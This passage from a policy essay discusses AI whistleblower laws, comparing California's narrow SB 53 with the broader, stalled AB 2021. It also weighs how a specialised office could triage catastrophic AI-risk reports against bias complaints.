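California's experience seems to support a narrow approach. Newsom vetoed the broader SB 1047 and a year later signed SB 53, which Anthropic supported. The Institute for Law and AI thought that SB 53's drafters had tried to minimise controversy rather than give workers the strongest protection they could.

The order of events complicates this account. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53*, an analysis of an early version that still covered contractors, records that an earlier committee had passed the bill 13 to 0 and that nobody had filed opposition on time. The main industry groups opposed the bill after Wiener had added transparency duties for developers. By September 2025, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it, according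 to the California Assembly. Most of Chamber of Progress's objections in the floor analysis concern safety plans, published reports and the cost threshold for models.

The San Francisco Public Press found in the legislature's files that opponents also objected to the early whistleblower sections. But the early votes suggest that protecting contractors was not what made the bill controversial. Those votes don't show that a bill covering discrimination would have passed, because every version of SB 53 was limited to very large harms.

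Another Californian bill tested a different kind of protection. In February 2026 Assemblymember Pilar Schiavo introduced AB 2021, the Whistleblower Protection and Privacy Act, and CalPrivacy (2026), the state's privacy regulator, sponsored it. It would have applied to any violation of the California Consumer Privacy Act, with no minimum harm. Mondaq describes its main terms:

- Whistleblowers whose complaints led to a fine would receive 15 to 33 percent of it.
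- They would need a lawyer to qualify, and the regulator could make the company pay reasonable legal fees.
- Employers could not retaliate against employees, contractors or agents who took part in a complaint.
- A worker would have three years to sue for reinstatement, back pay, other losses and, where appropriate, punitive damages.

Despite its title, the bill would have covered some uses of AI. From January 2027, CalPrivacy's rules under the same Act require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring and lending, to tell people about it and in many cases let them opt out. A contractor who discovered that a company was secretly scoring job applicants could have reported this under AB 2021 without proving that the scores were biased. Section 1102.5 would protect an employee who made the same report, but not the contractor.

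AB 2021 also shows how a legislature can discourage poor reports without limiting what workers can report. A lawyer who expects to be paid only if the regulator wins has a reason to turn away hopeless cases. But workers with modest but genuine complaints may struggle to find a lawyer, since a small fine would produce a small award.

The Assembly referred the bill to two committees on 2 March 2026, and LegiScan's *CA AB2021* (2026) lists no later action. The legislature's two-year session has since ended, so someone would have to reintroduce the bill. It died without a recorded vote, so it is hard to say whether legislators disliked the wide coverage, the payments to whistleblowers or the cost, or had other priorities.

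Some broad laws do pass, such as section 1102.5, New York's general statute and the British list. They may succeed because they cover all employers, so no single industry feels singled out. An AI bill, by contrast, faces a few rich companies with a strong interest in its details.

Passing a narrow law can also make a wider one less likely. Legislators may feel they have dealt with the issue, and other states may copy the wording, as Illinois did. In November 2025 Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he had no plans to update SB 53. OpenAI's request the next summer for wider incident reporting shows that such a law can change, but the request came only after a serious hack and was not about whistleblowers.

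### Could a catastrophic warning get lost?

A wide law carries the opposite risk, which is also realistic, that an urgent warning about a dangerous model will sit unread among hundreds of lesser complaints. Human resources matters were the largest group of reports in Stubben and Welch's data, according to JD Supra's *Report on Whistleblower Reporting*. Two people can send the SEC 12,000 tips in a year. Only three people receive reports through the European AI Office's tool.

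Legislators could protect reports of illegal bias, serious but legal harm and catastrophic danger in one statute, and send the catastrophic ones to a special office. Its staff would need technical knowledge and secure systems, since reports might include instructions for making a weapon. The Institute for Law and AI recommends a designated office or hotline for AI risks, preferably in an agency that already handles sensitive information.

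The office would cost money. When legislators considered SB 53 in September 2025, California's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its duties under the bill, including enforcement and critical incident reports. That is small compared with the revenue of the companies involved, but a state that set up the office without funding it would only add another place to send reports that nobody reads.

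But separate offices bring back the classification problem, because workers have to choose between them. Britain has more than 90 "prescribed persons", the regulators and other bodies that can receive protected reports, and a worker must reasonably believe that her concern falls within the remit of the one she picks. Some campaigners want a single Office of the Whistleblower to pass reports on. Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) reports that the government's initial view is that such an office is unnecessary, and that it may prefer an AI-assisted tool to direct workers to the right body.

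A better safeguard would protect workers who report to the wrong agency and require that agency to forward their reports promptly. A worker who found that a medical model missed heart attacks in women, for example, could then safely report it and let officials decide whether it was a safety failure or discrimination.

Officials would still have to set priorities. They could check every report for signs of imminent danger within a day and handle the rest in the usual order, without formally investigating each one. The main risk would then be to people who report bias. If the office handling catastrophic risks had the experts and the money, while discrimination reports went to a civil rights agency with a two-year backlog, the law would protect both groups of workers, but only those reporting catastrophic risks could expect an answer.
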